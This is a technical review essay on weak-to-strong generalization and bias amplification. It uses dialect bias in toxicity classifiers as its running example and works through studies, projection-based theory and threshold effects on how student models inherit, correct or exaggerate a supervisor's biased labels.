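Models may be becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copy fewer of a given supervisor's mistakes than smaller students do. But if supervisors and students both become more capable, supervisors may make fewer errors that students are also less likely to override.

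Checking with another model might also fail to catch an error that both models share. When Goel and colleagues had language models grade answers without a key, the graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A developer who used one language model to check another for dialect bias could find none because both models had the same bias.

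### Income predictions for men and women

These experiments measured overall accuracy, which can improve while a gap between groups stays the same. *Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured such a gap directly. A language model with 14 million parameters (Pythia 14M) supervised one with 410 million on the task of predicting, from 1994 US census data, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers calculated each model's demographic parity difference, which is the difference between the share of men and the share of women it predicted to be high earners.

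With ordinary training, the student's fairness gap was about the same as its supervisor's, although the student was almost 30 times larger. On other tasks, the same student handled deliberately altered text and unfamiliar writing styles better than its supervisor did, so its greater size seems to have made it more robust but not fairer.

Next, the researchers added a penalty to the supervisor's training:

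λ × (a − ā) × f(x)

Here a is 1 for one sex and 0 for the other, ā is its average, f(x) is the model's prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the data, the penalty measures whether average predictions differ between the sexes. The supervisor became fairer. A student trained on its labels in the ordinary way inherited the supervisor's smaller gap, as it had inherited the larger one, so it also became fairer, but no fairer than the supervisor.

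The student became fairer than its supervisor only when both models had the penalty, and adding the confidence loss reduced the gap further. The penalties reduced unfairness by up to 3 percentage points, or 60%, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5%. The pattern was similar with 70-million-parameter supervisors and with students of 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters.

The researchers had trained the student to reduce the gap, so we can't credit this improvement to its greater strength. They also did not test a penalty on the student alone, so the results don't show how much the supervisor's fairer labels contributed.

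A more basic difference from toxicity labels is that the census labels record people's incomes, not anyone's prejudiced judgement of them. If 30% of the men in a dataset and 20% of the women earn more than $50,000, a perfectly accurate model has a demographic parity difference of 10 percentage points. Removing that difference may be a good idea, for example if a lender will use the predictions, but it makes the model less accurate on its target labels, so it would not count as correction in the sense used here. The bias gap avoids this problem because it compares only harmless posts. Pawelczyk and colleagues did find the same pattern with a second measure, which compares the shares of male and female high earners that a model correctly identifies.

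### More examples from the affected group

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* comes closest to a direct test of a biased supervisor. The researchers trained image classifiers on photographs with a misleading pattern. In one set of 19,200 faces, all but 96 showed young women or old men. A supervisor trained on these photographs could learn to judge age by gender, and would then mislabel young men and old women. The researchers used it to label new photographs for a stronger student, then tested both models on a set with equal numbers of each combination of age and gender. They did the same with birds and their backgrounds, cats and dogs indoors and outdoors, and a set of nine object categories.

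When the students' photographs had the same imbalance as their supervisors', the students had higher average accuracy than their supervisors in all four datasets. In the three datasets with clearly defined groups, the students' lowest accuracy on any group was also higher than their supervisors' lowest. So a stronger student can partly override a bias that its supervisor learned from unbalanced data.

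The student's advantage usually shrank when the set of photographs was balanced, though one might expect it to grow. In each of those three datasets, the gain on the hardest group fell for seven or eight of the ten pairs of models as the share of exceptions rose to one half.

The supervisor's errors may explain this. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 40% of the faces that break the pattern and none of the others. In the unbalanced set, where exceptions make up 0.5% of the faces, only 0.2% of the labels are wrong. In a balanced set, where they make up half, 20% of the labels are wrong, and every wrong label is the one the pattern predicts. Balancing therefore gives the student many more young men, but also many more young men labelled "old".

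A developer who tries to fix a toxicity classifier's dialect bias by collecting more AAE posts could therefore make it worse if the same biased supervisor labels them. Dixon and colleagues reduced bias by adding Wikipedia passages, but nearly all of those labels were correct. In the photograph experiments, adding exceptions to the student's set helped when the supervisor had learned from balanced data.

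The researchers also tried a second round of training on only the examples the student was most confident about. With bird photographs, this improved accuracy on the hardest group more than the confidence loss did. When the supervisor was biased and the student's photographs were balanced, almost all the confident examples fitted the misleading pattern, and their labels were nearly always correct. The method therefore worked partly by discarding the exceptions, many of which were mislabeled.

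These experiments show that a stronger student can reduce a supervisor's bias. They compared pairs of vision models with different designs rather than students of increasing size, so they don't show whether an even stronger student would reduce it further. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that teachers and students differed more in their reliance on misleading patterns when the gap between their sizes was larger. It also found that students that learned from a debiased teacher were more biased than models that were debiased directly with the same method.

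Group bias can also pass from a smaller language model to a larger one. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter student model acquired a planted religious bias from text written by an 8-billion-parameter model. The effects for race, gender and class were smaller.

No published experiment appears to have put a dialect or identity bias into toxicity labels and measured the bias gap in students of increasing size. The closest is a small study, *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024), which trained early GPT models to continue sentences without becoming toxic. The average toxicity score was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for a strong model trained on the original non-toxic text. The paper reports a PGR of 0.373, but that is the share of the gap that remained.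 By the usual formula, the student closed 63% of the gap.

The study did not compare groups, and its toxicity scores came from Perspective, a service whose early versions rated harmless sentences as toxic when they contained words such as "gay". A student could therefore have lowered its score partly by mentioning gay people less often.

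## Why does a student copy some errors and not others?

Equally accurate supervisors can produce very different students. To explain why, theorists study simplified students, usually models with fixed internal features, where training adjusts only a final layer that combines those features into a score. Such a student copies the errors that its features can express and filters out the rest.

### Splitting an error in two

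Suppose a post's target score is 1 if it is hostile and 0 if it isn't, and a tenth of posts are in AAE, with the same share of hostile posts as the rest. The student has one feature for hostility and one for dialect, so it predicts

score = a + b × hostile + c × AAE

and training picks the a, b and c that minimise the average squared difference from the supervisor's scores.

Two hypothetical supervisors each score 90% of posts correctly and score the rest 0.6 too high. One makes this error on every post in African American English (AAE), and the other on every post whose character count is a multiple of ten, a property unrelated to hostility or dialect. Both have a mean squared error of 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.036.

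The first supervisor's student can copy its supervisor exactly by setting c to 0.6. It then has the same error, 0.036, and with a threshold of 0.5 it flags every harmless AAE post. The second supervisor's student has no feature for length, so its best fit is to raise every score by the average error, 0.06. Its error is 0.06² = 0.0036, a tenth of its supervisor's, and it flags no harmless posts.

In general, the supervisor's scores are g = f + e, where f is the target and e is the error. Training finds the scores closest to g among those the student can produce, much as dropping a perpendicular finds the closest point on a plane. This splits e into a part the features can express, e∥, and a part they cannot, e⊥. The two parts are at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem applies:

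supervisor's error = ‖e∥‖² + ‖e⊥‖²

where ‖·‖² is the average square over all posts. If the features can also express the target, the student's scores are f + e∥. Its error is ‖e∥‖², and its gain over the supervisor is ‖e⊥‖². For the supervisor misled by length, 0.036 = 0.0036 + 0.0324.

A student whose features cannot fully express the target loses part of that too. Li and Cai give the exact result:

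student's error = ‖f⊥‖² + ‖e∥‖²

gain = ‖e⊥‖² − ‖f⊥‖²

The student beats its supervisor only if it filters out more of the error than of the target.

The most accurate supervisor may therefore not be the best one to learn from. If the second supervisor added 0.9 instead of 0.6, its error would be 0.081, more than twice the first supervisor's, but its student's error would be 0.0081, less than a quarter of the other student's. In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they were structured. They leave open how often this happens with real supervisors.

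### What the disagreement reveals

The filtered error is also what separates the student's scores from the supervisor's. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call the average squared difference between the two the misfit, and they proved that

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The proof needs two assumptions. The student must be able to produce the target scores, and the set of scores it can produce must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The student's scores are the point in this set closest to the supervisor's. Because the set is convex, it contains the whole line segment from the student to the target, so no point on that segment is closer to the supervisor than the student is. The angle at the student, between the target and the supervisor, must then be at least 90 degrees.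 In the triangle these three points form, the squared distance from the supervisor to the target is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides.

Charikar and colleagues tested this on real data by having small networks supervise a larger one in predicting properties of molecules, such as solubility. The gain tracked the misfit, but not exactly. On one dataset, subtracting the misfit from the best supervisor's error gave a ceiling of 0.90 for the student's error, but the student's error was 1.07. On another, some ceilings were negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The theorem allows for extra error because the student can only approximate the target and has limited data, and this extra error was evidently not small. Still, the student with the lowest ceiling was the most accurate on two of the three datasets.

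A large misfit doesn't always mean the student has improved on its supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models in a simulation, giving the student the poorer features, the misfit matched the accuracy the student lost. The same thing happened without a swap when they sharply cut the pretraining data, because the eight-layer student then learned worse features than its two-layer supervisor. They concluded that "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features, not just to its size.

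A student can also filter out errors that its features could express. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved that a suitable penalty on large parameters lets a student compensate for a supervisor trained with too weak a penalty. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student has the same capacity as its supervisor but too few labelled examples to reproduce it exactly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) studied networks in which the stronger model is the wider one. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's, but with other stopping times or targets the gain is smaller or disappears.

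These filters treat errors and correct information the same way. Li and Cai give the example of a student that halves every score it learns. If the target is 1, the student answers correctly when the supervisor answers 2, but answers 0.5 when the supervisor correctly answers 1.

### Mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours

Toxicity labels are usually categories rather than scores. For categories, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a different explanation: a student corrects a mistake when copying it would force the student to make mistakes on similar inputs.

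One explanation depends on which inputs count as neighbours, for example posts that paraphrase each other. A student is robust if it gives neighbours the same label. When a mislabelled post has many correctly labelled neighbours, a robust student cannot copy the mistake without also mislabelling the neighbours, which would contradict most of its training labels.

Their theorem treats each target label separately. Suppose the supervisor mislabels a share α of harmless posts. For a fully robust student that fits the labels reasonably well,

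student's error ≤ disagreement with supervisor + α × (1 − 3c/2)

The number c measures how well the correct labels surround the mistakes. For example, if the student is right about 80% of the correctly labelled posts, the neighbours of that 80% must include more than c × 80% of the mislabelled posts. An extra term applies if the student is not fully robust.

In the earlier example of 10,000 posts, the supervisor mislabels 1,000 of the 8,000 harmless posts, so α is 12.5%. If those mistakes are scattered, and each mislabelled post has correctly labelled paraphrases, c can be close to 1. A robust student that overrides all 1,000 mistakes disagrees with the supervisor on 12.5% of harmless posts, and the theorem limits its error to about 6.25%. (Its real error is zero, so the limit is loose.)

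Suppose the 1,000 mislabelled posts are all the harmless posts in one dialect, and a post's neighbours are its paraphrases in the same dialect. Then every neighbour of a mislabelled post is also mislabelled, so c is zero. A student can flag every post in the dialect, agree with its supervisor everywhere and still be perfectly robust. The theorem guarantees only that the student's error will not exceed 12.5%.

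Counting a sentence in African American English (AAE) and its equivalent in another variety of English as neighbours would give the mislabelled AAE sentences many correctly labelled neighbours. But the student would correct the errors only if it also treated the two versions alike, and a student that can recognise the dialect fits its labels better by treating them differently. Identity terms raise a similar problem. "I am a gay man" and "I am a straight man" have the same target label, but a faithful paraphrase of the first still says that the man is gay, so paraphrasing does not turn one into the other.

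Lang and colleagues tested the theorem on film reviews with a very crude supervisor. It labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained model's sentence representations. The table covers the reviews the supervisor labelled, and the last column shows the worst of five training runs.

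| Actual sentiment | Supervisor's error | Estimated c | Limit from the theorem | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive reviews, so the gap between the two error rates grew from 22 points to 31. The theorem predicted which mistakes the student would correct, but the result comes from a single dataset, and the researchers could only estimate c with a rough search.

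Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach more pessimistic results from different assumptions in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They model a pretrained student as a mixture of several hidden ways of answering. The target is a student that uses the same ways of answering in different proportions, and the supervisor's labels are also biased within each one. In this model, training on the labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes. Showing the student some of the supervisor's answers and asking it to write better labels also leaves such an error, because the student never becomes certain which way of answering the examples call for. Somerstep and colleagues describe a procedure that reaches the target, but they consider it too idealised for practical use.

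### When the exceptions are rare

A model can also perform poorly on a group because its training data contain few examples from it. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei) presents a theory of this case alongside experiments with photographs. The minority group in the paper consists of examples that break a misleading pattern, such as a cow in a desert when most cows in the data stand in pastures.

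The theory depends on two fractions. The first, η_ℓ, is the minority's share of the labelled examples that train the supervisor. The second, η_u, is the minority's share of the unlabelled examples that the supervisor then labels for the student. A third fraction, η_t, is the minority's share of the test data.

Both models are linear and both can express the target, but the supervisor mixes the features that matter for the task with p_T − 1 features of the group. The student mixes them with at most as many. The formulas are simplest when the two models' group features have nothing in common and the student has plenty of unlabelled data:

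supervisor's error = σ²γ × [p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)² × D]

student's error = σ²γ × [1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)² × D]

Here σ² is the random noise in the supervisor's training labels, γ is the number of task features per labelled example, and D measures how far apart the groups are in the supervisor's features. In the general theorem, the student's 1 becomes a number that grows as the two models' group features overlap, and its second term becomes

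‖(η_u − η_ℓ)μ_T + (η_t − η_u)Ξμ_S‖² ÷ σ_ξ²

where μ_T and μ_S are the separations between the groups in the supervisor's and student's features, Ξ measures the overlap, and σ_ξ² is the spread within each group.

The student's formula makes sense because a regression is most reliable near the average of the data it was fit to. A student that lacks the supervisor's group features effectively learns the supervisor's predictions for the average mix of groups in the student's own data. Those predictions become less reliable as that mix moves further from the one in the supervisor's training data.

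The table applies the simple formulas to balanced test data with p_T = 2 and D = 20. Errors are in units of σ²γ.

| Minority share in supervisor's data | Minority share in student's data | Supervisor's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 6.05 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 6.05 | 5.05 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.20 | 2.80 |

When the two shares match, the student always beats its supervisor, given enough unlabelled data. If the supervisor's data were unbalanced, balancing the student's data removes most of the gain, as in the second row. In the last row, the student does worse than its supervisor, and more unlabelled data would not help.

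The photograph experiments fit this pattern. The researchers froze the features of five pretrained vision models and trained only the final layers, which is close to the theory's set-up. Adding exceptions to the student's data increased the gain in average accuracy in 36 of 40 comparisons when the supervisor's photographs were balanced, and reduced it in 32 of 40 when they were unbalanced.

Their remedy for mismatched shares, the second round of training on the student's most confident examples, also uses a different loss function:

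(1 − P^q) ÷ q

P is the probability that the student gives to the supervisor's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −log P, which grows without limit as P approaches zero. A higher q limits the influence of labels that the student rates as very unlikely. For a label with a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6 with cross-entropy and 1.4 with q = 0.7.

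The remedy raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, datasets and minority shares. The table gives the average improvement relative to ordinary training, so a rise from 60% to 63% would count as a 5% improvement.

| Photographs | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7.0% | 21.1% |
| Faces | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| Nine object categories | 11.7% | No defined groups |

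When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident examples mattered more than the new loss function. On bird photographs in that setting, retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered accuracy on the hardest group by 8.6 points, while replacing the new loss with cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4 points. The method needs no group labels, but it has two settings to tune. If the researchers used validation photographs to tune them, those photographs came from balanced, correctly labelled data.

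The theory covers errors on rare groups, but not systematic mislabelling of a group. Its label noise is independent of the input, and a supervisor with unlimited labelled examples would learn the target exactly. An annotator who reads African American English (AAE) as hostile would keep doing so after labelling more posts. The remedy may not work for such an annotator's labels either, because it worked partly by discarding examples the student was unsure about. A student that has learned to flag everything in AAE would be confident about those posts, so they would stay in the training set.

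### Two worlds with the same unlabelled data

A developer with no target labels can compare a student's answers with its supervisor's, or several supervisors' answers with each other. Li and Cai show why these comparisons aren't enough by constructing two indistinguishable worlds. Every input has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v.

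| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | ½u + v | −½u − v |
| Supervisor's scores | 2u + z + v | 2u + z + v |
| Student's scores | 2u + z | 2u + z |
| Misfit | 1 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student's error | 4.25 | 8.25 |

The inputs, the supervisor's scores, the student's scores and the misfit are the same in both worlds, and the student drops v in both. This makes the student worse than its supervisor by 1 in World 1, where the supervisor was right about v, and better by 3 in World 2, where the supervisor was wrong about it. Charikar and colleagues' theorem does not apply to either world, because the student cannot express the target.

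Adding a second supervisor does not help. Li and Cai include one whose scores, −2u + z − v, are also the same in both worlds. Comparing supervisors shows only how they differ, so it cannot reveal an error they all share.

It may not take many target labels to tell the worlds apart. The gain can be written as

gain = ‖g‖² − ‖s‖² − 2 × average of [target × (g − s)]

where g is the supervisor's score and s is the student's. Only the last term requires target labels. The average is +1 in World 1 and −1 in World 2, which gives gains of −1 and 3. The number of labels needed to tell whether the gain is positive depends on how large it is compared with the noise in the labels, not on the size of the student. In one simulation, Li and Cai needed 175 target labels to judge two unrelated comparisons reliably, and 749 to judge 256.

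A positive gain does not show that the student has avoided a particular bias. If a student copies its supervisor exactly, g − s and the gain are always zero, whether or not both are biased. To check for the bias, the developer needs target labels for posts in the affected dialect, and a random sample may contain very few such posts. If harmless posts in African American English (AAE) make up 1% of the total, a random sample of 200 posts has a 13% chance of including none.

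### Are stronger students more exposed?

If a stronger student is one with more features, it seems likely to inherit more bias. Adding a feature never reduces the inherited error, ‖e∥‖², although it also never increases the part of the target that the student misses. Without a feature for AAE, the first supervisor's student could only have raised every score by the same 0.06. Its error would have been 0.0036, and it would have flagged no harmless posts. Adding the feature makes its error ten times as large.

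A student's strength probably matters little when the bias is a penalty on a whole dialect, because African American English is so easy to recognise that even a weak student has the feature it needs to copy the penalty. The projection picture then predicts that students of every size will inherit the bias, not that the bias will grow with size. Strength would matter more for subtle biases. For example, if annotators misread a certain kind of irony as hostile, only a student that recognises the irony could copy their mistake.

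Training also favours some features over others. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyses linear students and finds that they copy the supervisor's error along the directions they learn and suppress it along weaker ones. The students also learn to ignore any feature that the target depends on but the supervisor lacks, even if they could have used it. For example, a student that can recognise friendly uses of a slur might learn to ignore the distinction if its supervisor cannot make it.

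A stronger model may also have better features rather than more of them. Liu and colleagues assume that the student represents groups more compactly than its supervisor, which is why it inherits less of the supervisor's error. Lang and colleagues note that a student that only counts words could copy the film-review rule exactly, by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", while the student with sentence representations could not. This is consistent with Burns and colleagues' finding that larger students copied fewer of a weak model's mistakes. Strength seems to protect a student from errors that its own features can't easily express, but not from a dialect penalty, which they can express easily.

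The projection formulas assume squared error, fixed features and enough data to find the best fit. Toxicity classifiers usually train with cross-entropy and then apply a threshold, so a small shift in scores can change many decisions or none. Li and Cai tested their theory only on synthetic data and leave open whether it extends to other loss functions. However, Charikar and colleagues repeated one simulation with a nonlinear final step, which breaks their convexity assumption, and the gain still matched the misfit.

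The assumption of fixed features may matter most. Full fine-tuning changes a model's features as well as its final layer, so a student could learn the feature it needs to copy an error it would otherwise have filtered out. With enough labels from the second supervisor, for example, it could learn to count characters.

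## When does a model exaggerate the bias in its labels?

A student can become more biased than its supervisor just by turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers. Suppose annotators label 60% of the harmless posts in a dialect "toxic", and nothing in the text separates those posts from the other 40%. A student that learns these labels well gives every harmless post in the dialect a 60% chance of being toxic, so at a 50% threshold it flags them all. If the annotators had labelled only 40% of the posts "toxic", a student trained on those labels would flag none.

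The table adds other harmless posts, of which the annotators flag a random 5%.

| Harmless dialect posts labelled "toxic" | Supervisor's bias gap | Gap if the student gives the likelier label | Gap if the student reproduces the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55 points | 100 points | 55 points |
| 40% | 35 points | 0 points | 35 points |

The first student nearly doubles one supervisor's gap and eliminates the other's, although the two supervisors are only 20 points apart. The developer's choice of threshold determines where the student switches from eliminating a gap to exaggerating it.

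All this depends on the student being unable to tell the flagged posts from the rest. If the 60% are exactly the posts that contain a certain word, a student that detects the word reproduces the gap, while a weaker student that detects only the dialect flags 100%. If the supervisor flags 40% instead, the weaker student flags none, and the stronger one still reproduces the supervisor's labels. So a stronger student may both amplify and correct bias less than a weaker one.

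### Students that keep the proportions

A language model that picks its answer at random, according to its own probabilities, will flag about 60% of the posts in the first row. Some image classifiers do much the same without any random choice. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) labelled small photographs "animal" or "object", but gave 30% of the cats the label "object". They then trained a large network until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. The network called roughly 30% of new cats objects and treated other animals almost normally, although the training labels didn't show which animals were cats. The best rule for those labels would have called every cat an animal.

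A similar experiment varied the share of wrong labels in one category from 0 to 100%. The network's error rate on new images rose roughly in step with that share, with no sudden jump at 50%.

Nakkiran and Bansal prove that copying the label of the most similar training example produces this pattern. For neural networks, they have experiments and a conjecture but no proof, and the conjecture applies only if the network can recognise the affected group. The pattern did not appear in a simpler network that confused cats with dogs. It disappeared when they stopped training early. Stronger penalties on large parameters, or a vote among several networks, also brought the answers closer to the more likely label.

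A vote among similar training examples shows how the change happens. The figures assume that each example's label is an independent draw.

| Labels in the vote | Posts flagged if 60% of labels are "toxic" | Posts flagged if 40% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% |

Averaging of this kind is also what protects a student from random label errors.

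### Sad faces and noisy labels

A model can strongly amplify even a slight bias in people's labels. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people 100 arrays each. Each array showed 12 faces for half a second, with expressions blended to varying degrees between sad and happy. Participants said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

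The researchers trained an image network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. It classified 65% of them as sad. The architecture did not cause the amplification, since the same network was 96% accurate when trained on the correct labels, and networks with other designs also amplified the bias.

Glickman and Sharot suspected noise was the cause, so they compared four sets of labels. "Bias" in the table is how far the share of "sad" answers exceeds 50%.

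| Training labels | Accuracy of the labels | Bias of the labels | Accuracy of the network | Bias of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
| Correct, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' answers | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random, but 53% "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The last row shows the threshold mechanism most clearly. With random labels, every array had a 53% chance of being labeled "sad", so the network called all of them sad. With nearly correct labels, most arrays have a clear answer that a small bias cannot change. The participants' answers fall between these two cases. If people call a slightly happy array sad 52% of the time, a network that always gives the more likely answer calls it sad every time.

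The network trained on people's answers was more accurate than those people but five times as biased toward answering "sad". The published figures imply that the network called about 49% of the happy arrays sad, compared with about 40% for people, and about 19% of the sad arrays happy, compared with about 34% for people.

This bias was towards one answer rather than against a group, and the researchers did not compare networks of increasing size. But toxicity annotators also disagree a lot, and a small bias against a dialect could cause many borderline posts to be classified as toxic.

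The bias then spread to other people. When a new group saw the network's answers after giving their own, their share of "sad" answers rose from 49.9% to 56.3% on average, and to 61.4% by the last block of trials. People who learned from other people's answers instead of the network's showed no significant amplification.

### Cooks, ovens and keyboards

The usual way of measuring amplification goes back to Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied models that label both the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. Their bias score for an activity and a gender is

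images labelled with both ÷ all images labelled with the activity and either gender

Women were the cooks in 67% of the cooking photographs used for training and in 84% of those the model labelled as cooking. Across 212 activities, the share of the more common gender rose by an average of 5.0 percentage points. A second model, which labelled 66 kinds of object, had an average increase of 3.6 points.

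In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found several problems with this measure. One is that it treats a gender as linked to an object if that gender appears in more than half of the object's images. The object dataset contained about 2.5 times as many men as women, and 56% of the people shown with ovens were men, so the measure linked ovens to men. But women were more likely than men to appear with an oven. When the model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

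The measure also can't show which label's errors caused the increase in bias. The share of men among people with keyboards rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions because the model too often labeled people with keyboards as men. Predicting too many keyboards in images of men could have produced the same rise, but the model predicted too few.

The model had labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky moved the decision threshold until the two figures matched, and the measured amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' correction method reduced it only to 0.021. Nearly all of the amplification on this dataset, at least by this measure, therefore came from where the threshold was set.

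Wang and Russakovsky proposed a directional measure that separates the effect of group on task from the effect of task on group and accounts for differences in group size. *DPA* (2024) argues that some measures based on how often labels occur together miss amplification in balanced datasets, and proposes measuring how well one label predicts another.

### Amplification by the best possible classifier

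Some amplification remains even if a student makes the best possible use of correct labels. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, analysed two classes whose features follow bell curves with the same spread. Let p be the share of examples in the commoner class, and D the distance between the classes' averages, measured in units of that spread. The most accurate classifier predicts the commoner class too often by

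1 − p − (1 − p) × Φ(β + D/2) − p × Φ(β − D/2)

where β = −ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ D, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When the classes are equally common, the expression is zero. If 75% of examples are in the commoner class, it gives these results:

| Distance between classes | Examples the best classifier assigns to the commoner class |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 89.0% |
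| 2 | 78.6% |
| 4 | 75.2% |

When the features carry little information about the class, the best guess is nearly always the more common class, and any attempt to restore the true proportions lowers accuracy. Simple classifiers also over-predicted the more common class on real data. In a dataset about drug use, 78% of examples belonged to that class, but the classifier assigned about 90% to it.

If a stronger student extracts more information from each post, D grows and this kind of amplification shrinks. Suppose a keyword search has gathered posts in a dialect, and 75% of them are toxic. A student that barely understands the posts flags almost all of them, while one that reads them well flags close to the 75% that are toxic. But better reading does not help with the 60% of harmless posts that annotators mislabelled at random, because the text contains no clue to which ones they mislabelled.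 D is zero for those posts however capable the student is.

Leino and colleagues also identified an avoidable kind of amplification. Models trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, tend to give too much weight to weakly informative features when data are scarce. If most of these features point towards one class, the model overpredicts that class, even if both classes are equally common. Adding data or removing the weak features reduced the effect. In a network that predicted whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph "attractive", removing these features eliminated 95% of the overprediction. Dialect words that are each slightly associated with "toxic" could have a similar effect on a student model trained on few labels, though they did not test this.

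### Does amplification grow with the model?

Hall and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments on this question. They randomly divided the categories of an image collection into "positive" and "negative" classes, then created two groups by inverting the colours of some images. At one setting, they inverted 20% of positive images and 80% of negative ones, so 80% of the inverted images were negative. If a network classified 85% of the inverted images as negative and 85% of the rest as positive, its amplification was 5 percentage points.

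Networks trained to detect inversion were 96% to 100% accurate, so a student could always use it as a shortcut. The researchers varied the network, the data and the length of training, usually with 20 repetitions.

| What varied | What happened to amplification |
|---|---|
| Strength of the link between group and class | Absent when there was no link; generally grew with the link until it was nearly perfect |
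| Depth (8 to 110 layers), width or penalty on large parameters | Lowest at medium capacity and higher on either side |
| Amount of training data (10% to 100% of the set) | Highest at intermediate amounts |
| Training time | Highest early on, then fell, with a slight rise at the end |

Low-capacity networks probably amplified the bias because inversion was easier to detect than the object in the picture. Hall and colleagues suggest that high-capacity networks could recognise both, and used inversion to become more confident. The evidence for this second explanation is weaker. Among larger networks, overconfidence and amplification rose together, but among smaller ones, amplification fell as overconfidence rose.

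Accuracy was a poor guide to amplification because it kept rising with depth and width, even where amplification had started to rise again. Accuracy was highest when the penalty on large parameters was 0.00019, but amplification was lowest at 0.00052.

Two further experiments tested whether networks amplified the bias because the shortcut was easy to learn. In the first, the researchers swapped the tasks, so that the network had to detect whether a picture was inverted, while the object in the picture defined the group. Early in training, the network reduced the bias instead of amplifying it. In the second, they blended two photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. Networks reduced the bias when the group photograph was faint, but began to amplify it, and did so increasingly, as that photograph became more visible than the class photograph.

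Toxicity detection resembles the condition with the easy shortcut, because African American English (AAE) is easier to recognise than hostility. A small classifier might therefore rely on dialect more than a larger one would. However, the class labels in these experiments were correct, so a network that learned to recognise the objects could fit the exceptions better. If annotators have mislabelled the harmless AAE posts, understanding the posts better doesn't help the student fit those labels, and the improvement from low to medium capacity may not occur.

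Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) give model size a different role in their mathematical theory, *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. They train one simplified network on two groups together and measure the gap in its error between the groups, then divide this by the gap in error between two networks trained on one group each. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification. In their main analysis of training time, the ratio was generally above 1 when the network had more parameters than training examples and below 1 when it had fewer. Longer training moved the ratio further from 1 in both cases.

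Hall and colleagues saw the most amplification early in training. That does not necessarily contradict this result for large networks, because the two studies measured different things. A student could have a ratio of 1 by Subramonian and colleagues' definition and still flag far more harmless posts than its supervisor did.

They did use wrong labels in one test, where they coloured handwritten digits red or green at random and flipped the labels of 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A single network trained on both colours had a smaller difference in error between them than two networks trained on one colour each, apparently because it also learned about green digits from the cleaner red labels. Training on several dialects together could help in the same way if the label errors in each are random and affect a minority of posts.

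Experiments with more recent models also give size a mixed record:

- *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) trained image generators on sets of sixes and nines in unequal proportions. A model with two encoding blocks nearly reproduced the proportions, while models with three to six blocks exaggerated them. Adding parameters without adding blocks made little difference, so depth seems to have mattered more than size.
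- *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) made 26 comparisons between smaller and larger versions of the same model. The larger version was better at general image recognition in 25 of them, by 2.63% on average. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy for the worst-served group fell in 16 comparisons, by 0.56% on average over all 26. On pictures of cars with misleading surroundings, it fell in 13 and rose in 12, with an average fall of 4.22%.
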